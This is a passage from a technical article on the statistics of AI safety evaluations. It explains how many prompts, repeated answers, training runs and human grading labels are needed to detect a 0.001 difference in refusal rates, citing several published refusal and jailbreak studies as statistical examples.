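| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 8,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 16,000 |
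| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.55% | 78,000 |
| 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 148,000 |

We can check the first row against the exact test. If all discordant prompts favour model B, a significant result requires at least six of them. With 6,000 prompts, we would expect six on average, but we would get at least six only about 55% of the time. With 7,900 prompts, that probability rises to 80%.

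In the last row, the two models' failures are unrelated, so the number of prompts needed is the same as for two separate samples. Pairing is useful only to the extent that both models fail on the same prompts. A discordant share of 0.5% means that model B also fails on 70% of the prompts that model A fails on. That may be plausible for two versions of one model, but it's less likely for models from different developers.

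Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. At true rates of 0.990 and 0.991, a comparison would need about 103,000 prompts if the correlation were 0.3 and about 44,000 if it were 0.7. The figure of 39,000 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74, just above that range. These tests mostly measure ability, so the correlation for refusals could be higher or lower, and a developer would have to estimate it from earlier runs.

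Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a paired test to check whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. Such changes leave most answers the same, but even when they ran the same Llama model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of its 25,282 answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a difference of 0.001 would take about 103,000 prompts. Refusal tests may show fewer such changes, since the Llama model answered only about 42% of the questions correctly and so had many more answers that could change in either direction.

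The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues highlight as detected is 0.3 percentage points (0.003), on about 20,000 questions. A one-sided test, which can detect only a decline, gave a p-value of 0.025 for all questions together. A two-sided test would have given 0.050, right at the threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable when the only question is whether a change made the model worse, but the tester has to choose it before seeing the result. If 4.2% of answers changed, as in this comparison, detecting a difference of 0.001 with a two-sided test would take about 330,000 questions.

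They also suggest leaving out questions that both models are almost certain to answer alike, since these cost money and carry no information about the difference. To find such questions, they ran a Llama model ten times on a set of 12,032 and flagged those whose result never changed. Leaving these out removed almost half of the set but kept about 86% and 89% of the discordant questions in two later comparisons.

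For refusals, this means concentrating on prompts near the limit of what the models can handle. Six discordant prompts that all favor the same model are just as statistically significant in a set of 600 hard prompts as in a set of 6,000 ordinary ones, but the difference in scores is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The smaller set takes less work to run and can show which model is safer on hard prompts, but its scores no longer estimate how often either model fails on the original set.

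### Overlapping confidence intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is too strict a test for a reader without paired data. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. The difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, not as a plain sum.

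Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of overlapping intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, where the difference has a p-value of 0.03. According to the guide, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the intervals don't overlap, and it isn't significant if one interval contains the other's estimate.

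The second shortcut fails when both models answered the same prompts. Suppose model A fails on 60 of 6,000 prompts, and model B fails on 54 of those 60 and on no others. Their scores are 0.990 and 0.991, with textbook intervals of 0.9875 to 0.9925 and 0.9886 to 0.9934. Each interval contains the other model's score, and a test for independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.57. But the models' results differ on only six prompts, all in model B's favour, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.031. The separate intervals include uncertainty about how hard the prompts are, which affects both models alike and mostly cancels out when they are compared on the same prompts.

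### Miller's advice on comparisons

Miller calls the precision gained from a paired calculation "free", because it requires no additional answers. He also wants developers to publish the difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. With the correlation r, a reader can reconstruct the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

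paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

For scores of 0.990 and 0.991 on 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.0014 if the scores are independent and 0.00075 if their correlation is 0.7. The difference of 0.001 is 0.7 standard errors in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so it is not significant in either. For related prompts, such as translations, Miller gives a version of the paired formula that treats each group as a unit.

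He illustrates the advice with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 percentage points, so a reader who counted wins would choose it. Galleon leads on the third by 2.5 points. This is the smallest of the three differences but the only significant one, because the test has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought's leads come from one test with 164 questions and another with 250 problems in each of ten languages.

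Miller also advises developers to calculate the power of a test before running it. In his example, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions, so he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. That rule shouldn't be used for a difference of 0.001, which is 30 times smaller. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the same calculation would require 900 times as many, or about 872,000. The figures above are lower because scores vary much less in a refusal evaluation near 1 than in Miller's example, but those figures are still far above 1,000.

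When the number of prompts is fixed, the formula can be solved for the smallest difference the test would reliably detect. With 10,000 prompts and a discordant share of 0.5%, this is about 0.002, so a developer who cares about differences of 0.001 would know in advance that the test is too small. Miller's full formula also accounts for collecting several answers to each question, which can reduce the number of questions needed.

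### A published example

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the discordant counts for a large refusal study of eleven models that accept both images and text. Each model received the same harmful requests with and without access to tools for zooming in, tagging images, reading text in them and running code, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Every model's failure rate, averaged over the three benchmarks, was higher with tools, and the mean increase across models was 5.7 percentage points.

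In the McNemar table, b is the number of requests that a model handled safely only without tools, and c is the number it handled safely only with them. In all 33 comparisons, b is greater than c and the p-value is below 0.05. The table below shows five of them, with discordant shares and the differences implied by b and c calculated from the published counts and the size of each benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Prompts | b | c | Discordant share | Increase in failures implied by b and c | Increase in published failure rates | p |
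|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 107 | 54 | 9.6% | 3.2 points | 3.1 points | 0.00004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VLSBench | 2,241 | 171 | 60 | 10.3% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | below 0.00001 |
| Kimi-K2.5, VLSBench | 2,241 | 236 | 192 | 19.1% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points | 0.038 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo, HoliSafe | 4,016 | 852 | 296 | 28.6% | 13.8 points | 17.1 points | below 0.00001 |
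| Qwen3.5, MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 191 | 121 | 18.6% | 4.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.00007 |

Claude Opus 4.7's comparison on MM-SafetyBench has the fewest discordant prompts of all 33, at 161. They split two to one, which would almost never happen by chance with so many prompts. Disagreement in both directions weakens the evidence. Kimi-K2.5's lead of 44 prompts is barely significant because 428 prompts changed in total, whereas a lead of six is significant when no prompts change in the other direction.

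In the Qwen3.5 row, the discordant counts imply that tools raised the failure rate by 4.2 points, but the published rates rise only from 41.1% to 41.5%. Both can't be correct for the same 1,680 pairs of answers, and several other rows have smaller mismatches. If the published rates are right, the difference is about seven prompts, which would be far from significant with about 300 discordant prompts. The overall finding doesn't depend on this comparison, since the counts and the rates point in the same direction for every model and benchmark.

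All of these differences are far larger than 0.001, which is fewer than two prompts on MM-SafetyBench. If the models disagreed as often as the two versions of Claude Opus 4.7 did there, detecting a difference of 0.001 would take about 750,000 prompts. Tools probably don't explain all of that disagreement, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second try.

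## Repeated runs and the variation they reduce

Repeating a refusal evaluation on the same prompts shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how the score would change with other prompts or with a second model trained in the same way. Testers therefore have to choose what to repeat based on the claim they want to support.

| Claim | What the tester has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint is safer on these prompts | Answers |
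| This checkpoint is safer on prompts like these | Prompts, and sometimes answers |
| This training method yields safer models | Whole training runs, as well as prompts and answers |

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. Suppose each of two checkpoints always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the first fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts while the second fails on 9. The second is certainly safer on these prompts, but another 1,000 prompts could easily have reversed the order, so it is still uncertain whether it is safer on prompts in general. It is even less certain that its training method produces safer models, because each method has produced only one model.

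Sometimes a developer needs only the first claim, for example when checking each new model against a list of requests that earlier models mishandled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares such cases to a driving theory test with published questions. Wang argues that in most evaluations the questions stand for a wider ability, so the analysis has to allow for the choice of questions.

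### Two sources of error in one score

Let θ be a prompt's failure probability, the share of unsafe answers the model would give if we sent it that prompt a very large number of times. A tester draws n prompts, collects K answers to each and averages all the labels.

For a single prompt, one answer has variance θ(1 − θ), so the average of K answers has variance θ(1 − θ)/K. Prompts also differ in θ, which adds Var(θ). Averaging over n independent prompts divides both parts by n:

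variance of the failure rate = Var(θ)/n + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nK)

E is the average over all prompts of this kind. Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. K appears only in the second part, so repeated answers can't reduce data noise.

With one answer per prompt, the two parts add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the overall failure rate. E[θ(1 − θ)] equals p − E[θ²] and Var(θ) equals E[θ²] − p², so the E[θ²] terms cancel. The ordinary standard error of a single run therefore includes both sources of error, whatever their relative sizes.

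How much extra runs reduce the standard error depends on the shares of the variance that come from Var(θ) and θ(1 − θ). With 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 1% and one answer per prompt, the standard error is 0.0031. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, Var(θ) is zero, and ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error to 0.0010. If ten prompts always fail and the other 990 never do, θ(1 − θ) is zero for every prompt, and extra runs leave the standard error at 0.0031. The middle column below shows a case in between, where 20 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail.

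| Answers per prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 20 prompts fail half the time | 10 prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0031 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 |

These standard errors apply to the second claim, which is about prompts like these. For the first claim, only the second part of the formula applies, so the standard error for the last column is zero after a single run.

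The last column also shows two ways to get the uncertainty wrong. Every run would produce the same ten failures and a score of exactly 0.990, so a tester who estimated the uncertainty from the spread between runs would report zero. A tester who treated ten runs as 10,000 independent answers would report a standard error of 0.0010, a third of the correct value. Answers to the same prompt form a group, as translations of one request do, and the correlation within the group is Var(θ) ÷ p(1 − p).

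Two runs are enough for a first estimate of the shares. Two answers to the same prompt get different labels with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so half the share of labels that change between the runs estimates E[θ(1 − θ)]. Suppose each run has 10 failures in 1,000 prompts, and six of those prompts fail in both runs. Eight labels then differ between the runs, which gives 0.008 ÷ 2 = 0.004 for E[θ(1 − θ)] and leaves about 0.0059 for Var(θ). Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error from 0.0031 to 0.0025, but more runs could not reduce it below 0.0024. With only eight changed labels the estimate is rough, and the true share could well be half or twice as large.

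### Whether to add answers or prompts

A tester collecting 10,000 answers could get ten for each of 1,000 prompts or one for each of 10,000. The variance from differences between prompts is ten times smaller with 10,000 prompts. The variance from differences between answers to the same prompt is the same either way, since it depends only on the total number of answers. For claims about prompts in general, new prompts are therefore at least as good as repeated answers, as long as they are equally relevant and unrelated to the old ones. Repeated answers are useful when new prompts are expensive, for instance because biology experts have to write them.

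Repeated runs are also the only way to find out how often one particular prompt fails. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a prompt's failure probability could still be as high as 63% after three safe answers. The limit falls to 26% after ten safe answers and 3% after a hundred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a conventional test of about 90 prompts, with three answers each, with deeper sampling of the same prompts. Models with similar scores in the conventional test could have substantially different failure rates in the deeper one. Part of that difference may come from settings, because the deeper test also used higher temperatures and Broadwater counts incoherent answers as failures. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent, because they can share temporary server conditions,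 and that calculated uncertainties may then be too small.

For a comparison of two models on the same prompts, the formula becomes

variance of the difference = Var(θ_A − θ_B)/n + (E[θ_A(1 − θ_A)] + E[θ_B(1 − θ_B)])/(nK)

A prompt on which both models fail equally often adds nothing to the spread of θ_A − θ_B, so the first part can be very small for similar models. Repeated answers then help much more than they do for a single score.

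Suppose model A fails half the time on 20 of 1,000 prompts. Model B fails half the time on 18 of those 20 and never on any others. The safe-response rates are 0.990 and 0.991. With one answer per prompt, the difference has a standard error of 0.0032, and with ten it has one of 0.0012. The limit is 0.0007, which is still too large, because a difference of 0.001 is only 1.4 times that. No number of runs on these 1,000 prompts could show that model B is safer on prompts like these. For 80% power, the tester needs more prompts:

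| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 11,400 | 114,000 |
| 100 | 4,700 | 466,000 |

Collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one cuts the number of prompts needed to about a seventh but raises the total number of answers by almost half. It is easier to show that model B is safer on these particular 1,000 prompts than on prompts in general. Showing this with 80% power takes about 75 runs of each model.

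Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for a large number of model pairs, mostly on tests of ability, and found that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05 if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. In one comparison of two training runs on a larger coding test, the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the total error to about a quarter of its original size. Averaging may help less with refusals, because a model that has learned to refuse a kind of request may do so every time, and extra answers to those prompts then add very little.

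### Temperature and random seeds

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so different seeds can lead to different choices.

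A tester who fixes the seed may get the same score every time, but that score still comes from a single draw. Wang adds that a fixed seed works only for the exact same model, so it doesn't make a comparison between two models more precise.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in total. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers. Part of this variation comes from the partial compliance category. The average share of prompts with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance was counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% when it was counted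 as safe.

Larsen then measured how often a single answer matches the majority label for its prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority of five answers, one answer matched for 98.7% of prompts with greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Even with greedy decoding, the single answer differed from the majority for about 11 of the 876 prompts, whereas a difference of 0.001 is less than one prompt.

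In any given run, some prompts come out safer than usual and others less safe. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the 7.5 percentage points are not the error in the run's overall score. To label each prompt correctly, Larsen advises one answer under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures. Those are far too few to establish a difference of 0.001 between two averages.

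The majority label is also the wrong summary for a failure rate. A prompt with two unsafe answers in 20 fails 10% of the time, but its majority label is safe. If every prompt were like this, a majority vote would give the model a perfect score. The tester should instead average all the labels, which Wang notes leaves the expected score unchanged.

Temperature is a condition of the test, so runs at different temperatures don't count as repeats. Pooling them averages over settings that may have different failure rates. Larsen's lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, occurred at a temperature of 1.0, possibly because some answers there were too incoherent to help anyone. If users receive answers at a temperature of 1.0, the tester should repeat the test at 1.0 with different seeds.

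### Variation without random sampling

Greedy decoding often returns different text for the same prompt, although in principle it should return the same text every time. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the response may then differ, including whether the model refuses.

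Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batch conditions change a safety label. The first of four experiments used three small models with greedy decoding and batches of up to 32 prompts. Between batch conditions, 0.51% of the labels on safety tasks changed, compared with 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate changes and found only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had labeled differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, based on a single reviewer's judgment.

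In a more targeted experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases on one server. With the standard software, 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that rounding caused the 22 label changes. But the test covered three small models and one type of hardware, and all 55 cases came from the first experiment's list of label changes, so it doesn't show how many changes the kernels would prevent elsewhere.

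In the third study, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) encoded 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets. They sent the encoded requests to four open models under greedy decoding. When they repeated a condition, only 12% to 58% of the answers were exactly the same, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped.

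Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It varied by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model, a range they call a "measured resolution floor". This floor applies to a single run, because the average of many runs varies less. Even the lower end of the range is ten times as large as a difference of 0.001.

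We can compare these flip rates with 0.001 by asking how much of the change survives in the average. If a share f of n labels flips and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the score typically changes by √(f/n):

| Flip rate | Flips in 1,000 prompts | Typical change in the score | Prompts at which that change falls to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Kadadekar, corrected) | 1.6 | 0.0013 | 1,600 |
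| 0.51% (Kadadekar, automatic) | 5 | 0.0023 | 5,100 |
| 1.0% (Zhang and colleagues, lowest) | 10 | 0.0032 | 10,000 |
| 4.3% (Zhang and colleagues, highest) | 43 | 0.0066 | 43,000 |

On 1,000 prompts, even the lowest of these rates can produce an apparent gain of 0.001 in an unchanged model.

Flips don't always cancel. In Kadadekar's largest experiment, with 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In another, which varied the other prompts in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues found that flips nearly canceled in their tests but warn against expecting this elsewhere. A shift in one direction does not shrink as the prompt set grows. If flips at a rate of 0.51% split 159 to 81, the score would change by about 0.0017 even on a million prompts. Two models being compared should therefore run on the same software with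 the same batch settings, preferably those that users will get, as Kadadekar recommends.

All these figures come from open models, most of which are small and many of which mishandle far more than 1% of harmful requests. The flip rate has to be lower when almost every answer is safe. If two runs each have ten failures in 1,000, at most 20 labels can differ, or 2%. Flip rates across Kadadekar's 15 models ranged from 0% to 2.39%, so a developer can't take a rate from another model and has to run its own test at least twice. A simple warning sign is the share of answers whose text changes between batch settings, which correlated with the flip rate at 0.91 across the 15 models.

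### Runs that also change the prompts

Some testers draw new prompts for every run. Suppose a tester does three runs, each time collecting one answer to each of 200 unsafe prompts picked at random from a large collection. The three scores differ both because the prompts changed and because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With a failure rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.0070 for each score and 0.0041 for the average of the three.

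Another tester sends the same 200 prompts three times. The average then has a standard error between 0.0041, if all prompts are equally risky, and 0.0070, if the same two prompts always fail and the three scores are therefore identical. Both testers could report "the mean of three runs, with its standard deviation", but the first tester's standard deviation would reflect variation in both prompts and answers, and the second's only variation in answers. A reader who didn't know which design was used could easily think the second result was more precise.

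Fresh draws suit the second claim because their spread includes variation from the choice of prompts. But the tester can't tell how much of the spread comes from the answers, or whether more answers per prompt would help. Sending one fixed set of 600 prompts three times would separate the two sources, but it would require three times as many answers. If the collection has only 600 prompts, any two draws of 200 will share about 67 prompts, and the runs will no longer be independent.

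In a comparison, both models should get the same prompts in each run, even if the prompts change between runs. Otherwise the tester loses the benefit of pairing.

Three runs are also too few to measure the spread of scores reliably. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times that value. Calculating the standard error from the individual labels is better, since there are usually hundreds or thousands of them. Wang likewise finds that the spread between whole runs can be quite an inaccurate measure of prediction noise, and that using the result for each question makes the estimate substantially more accurate.

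### Repeating the training

A training run also involves chance. The seed may determine the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights, so the same method can produce a somewhat safer or less safe model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true safe-response rate between models trained with the same method. If a developer trains R models with each of two methods, this variation alone gives the measured difference between the methods a standard error of σ√(2/R), however many prompts and answers the evaluation uses.

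The table shows how many models per method a t-test needs for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.001, even if the developer knows every model's exact true rate.

| σ between training runs | Standard error with one model per method | Models needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 17 |
| 0.002 | 0.0028 | 64 |
| 0.005 | 0.0071 | 394 |

There is little published evidence on σ for models that are almost always safe, but repeated training runs of smaller models have differed by much more than 0.001. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three versions of a safety training method on Qwen3-8B. Two seeds differed by up to 0.023 in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and by up to 0.080 in over-refusal on XSTest. These are the largest gaps across many stages of training, so they overstate the typical gap. Even if σ were only 0.0016,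 a tenth of what a gap of 0.023 suggests, detecting a difference of 0.001 would take about 40 models per method. *Safety for Whom?* also warns against interpreting small differences as stable effects.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models further on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken their refusals, and repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the answers could explain part of this gap. With 440 prompts, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically be up to 0.05 apart even if the five models were equally safe. The rest probably comes from differences between the training runs, although Fraser and colleagues chose this case because its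 gap was the largest.

Small tests can't separate variation between training runs from variation between sampled answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that two training runs with identical settings produced models that refused 20% and 40% of harmful requests. The test had only ten prompts and sampled one answer to each, so this is a difference of two refusals, which could come from the training, the sampling or both.

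Researchers who make a claim about a training method also have to say which models the method is for. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models (models that have not yet had such training), each with a billion parameters. The base models came from 25 collections of training data, with three seeds for each. Chang and colleagues ran the safety training twice on each base model, changing only the order of the examples, and collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

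The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the base model for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. These estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for the data runs from 12% to 70%), but they suggest that repeating only the safety training leaves out much of the variation. Among models with the same data, almost two thirds of the variance came from the base model. A developer who wants to improve one particular base model can ignore the variation between base models. A researcher who recommends a method to others needs several base models and should test that method and the alternative on each, so that differences between the base models largely cancel.

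The base model also influences which prompts cause failures. Two models from the same base had almost the same failure rate on each prompt, with an average correlation of 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. With a new base model trained on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a base model. Chang and colleagues retrained one base model twice from its original seed, on their own hardware, and the results were barely more similar to the original than a model with a different seed was.

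Because training is expensive, many studies repeat only part of it. *HARC* (2026) reports three training runs of its own safety method but only one of each comparison method. The three runs show that its own results are fairly stable, but one of the other methods may have had an unlucky run. *SHARD* (2026) kept the trained weights fixed, because retraining all of its models was too expensive, and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. The paper acknowledges that this measures the variation in answers and doesn't replace repeated training.

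As with discordant prompts, a minimum number of training runs is needed to reach significance with a permutation test, which compares the observed split with all the ways of dividing the same scores between two methods. With three models per method there are 20 such divisions, so even if all three models from one method outscore all three from the other, the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. With four per method, the same complete separation gives 2 ÷ 70 = 0.029. A t-test can reach significance with fewer models, but it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and three scores are too few to check this.

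*SafeEvo* (2026) measures variation across both training runs and prompts. It compares training a selected part of a model (a "circuit") with training a random part of the same width. It uses four seeds per condition, and a bootstrap over 159 harmful prompts shows a difference for each of three model families. For Llama, the comparison also includes 18 models with random parts. The worst of the four circuit models complied with 8.81% of the harmful prompts, and the best of the 18 others with 11.32%. If the choice of part made no difference, the chance that the four circuit models would have the four lowest rates is 1 in 7,315. This is convincing evidence about a training method, but the gap is about 25 times as large as 0.001.

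## Errors that more data does not remove

Adding prompts, answers or training runs reduces random error, which is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. It does not reduce bias, which pushes the score in the same direction every time. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, its error rate will be the same on a million prompts as on a thousand, and the larger test will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

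### What grading errors do to a score

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags an unsafe answer, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a safe one. If a model's true failure rate is p, the grader flags a share Se of the unsafe answers and a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones:

observed failure rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

If the true failure rate is p = 0.01 and the grader has sensitivity Se = 0.90 and specificity Sp = 0.995, the measured failure rate is 0.00900 + 0.00495 = 0.01395. The tester therefore measures a safe-response rate of 0.986 when the true rate is 0.990, and more than a third of the flagged answers are false alarms. With a million independent answers, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 0.0137 to 0.0142, far from the true value of 0.0100.

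Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here because there are 99 safe answers for every unsafe one. A one-point drop in specificity raises the observed failure rate by almost a full percentage point, while the same drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.01 points.

When a grader makes errors at the same rates for two models, the true difference between their failure rates is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. In this example the factor is 0.895, so a true difference of 0.001 appears as 0.0009, which hardly matters. Error rates that differ between the models are a more serious problem. Suppose both models fail 1% of the time, but the grader's specificity is 0.995 for model A's answers and 0.994 for model B's, perhaps because model B's refusals discuss the dangerous topic at greater length. The observed failure rates are then 0.0140 and 0.0149, a gap of about 0.001 with no true difference.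 With a million prompts per model, this gap would be almost six standard errors, which is highly significant.

Such a small difference in specificity is also hard to rule out, because people would have to label about 86,000 safe answers from each model to detect it with 80% power.

### The hate score of GPT-5.5

The GPT-5.5 system card has an example of an error much larger than 0.001. In the hate category of the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.943. OpenAI found that the lower score was due to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such requests, so the evaluation had counted permitted answers as failures.

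More runs on the same prompts would have made the 0.868 more precise but not more accurate. OpenAI doesn't explain why the problem affected GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have declined more of the translations, in which case the evaluation penalized GPT-5.5 for refusing less.

OpenAI left the score in the table with a footnote and didn't print a corrected score. The table also shows an equally large drop for extremism, from 1.000 to 0.925, without a footnote. The scores alone don't show whether that drop reflects worse behavior or another grading problem.

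### Correcting the score with human labels

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the formula for the observed failure rate can be solved for the true one:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − (1 − Sp)) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01395 − 0.005) ÷ 0.895 = 0.010. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when language models grade other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates and notes that it assumes the grader does better than random guessing.

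In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates by having people label a subsample of the answers. This adds uncertainty of its own. Let n be the number of answers the grader labeled, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the human-labeled set. With q for the observed failure rate, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

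Only the first term shrinks when the tester runs more prompts. The other two depend on the number of human labels:

| Answers graded | Bias without correction | Standard error without correction | Standard error after correction, 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe answers labeled by people | Standard error after correction, 10,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 | 0.0042 |
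| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0012 | 0.0028 | 0.0015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |

With 1,100 human labels, the standard error never falls below 0.0025, even with a million graded answers. The correction removes a bias of 0.004 but leaves too much uncertainty to measure a difference of 0.001.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler correction called prediction-powered inference (PPI). People label a random subsample of the answers. The tester calculates how much higher the grader's failure rate is than the human one on that subsample, then subtracts the difference from the grader's failure rate on all the answers. A refined version, PPI++, weights the grader's labels by how informative they are. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has a smaller variance than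 the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

The next table applies their formulas to the same grader. It shows how many randomly chosen answers people would have to label to measure one model's failure rate to within ±0.001 (a 95% interval), if the grader could label an unlimited number.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels only, no grader | 38,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 28,000 |
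| PPI | 23,000 |
| PPI++ | 16,000 |

A fairly good automatic grader saves between a quarter and three fifths of the human work, but measuring a difference of 0.001 still takes a lot of work.

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when failures are rare, because the tester can add unsafe answers from elsewhere to the human-labeled set. If about 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten unsafe ones, too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity well. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased even if the labeled set and the test have different shares of unsafe answers, as long as the grader makes errors at the same rates on both. Those rates may differ if the added answers come from another model.

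Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths questions with known answers, where Gemma was actually ahead by 0.003. Raw labels from another model, Mistral Large, wrongly put Gemma behind, with a difference of −0.046 (95% interval −0.078 to −0.016). A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models moved the estimate further from the true value, to −0.089. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave −0.009, and its interval of −0.084 to 0.059 included the true value.

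Fiedler had checked whether the grader's quality differed between the two models, and the interval for the difference included zero. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to justify using one set of error rates for both models, especially when they are nearly tied. One would expect a grader to do much better than this one on plain refusals, but the differences in a refusal evaluation are also much smaller.

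### How often safety graders agree with people

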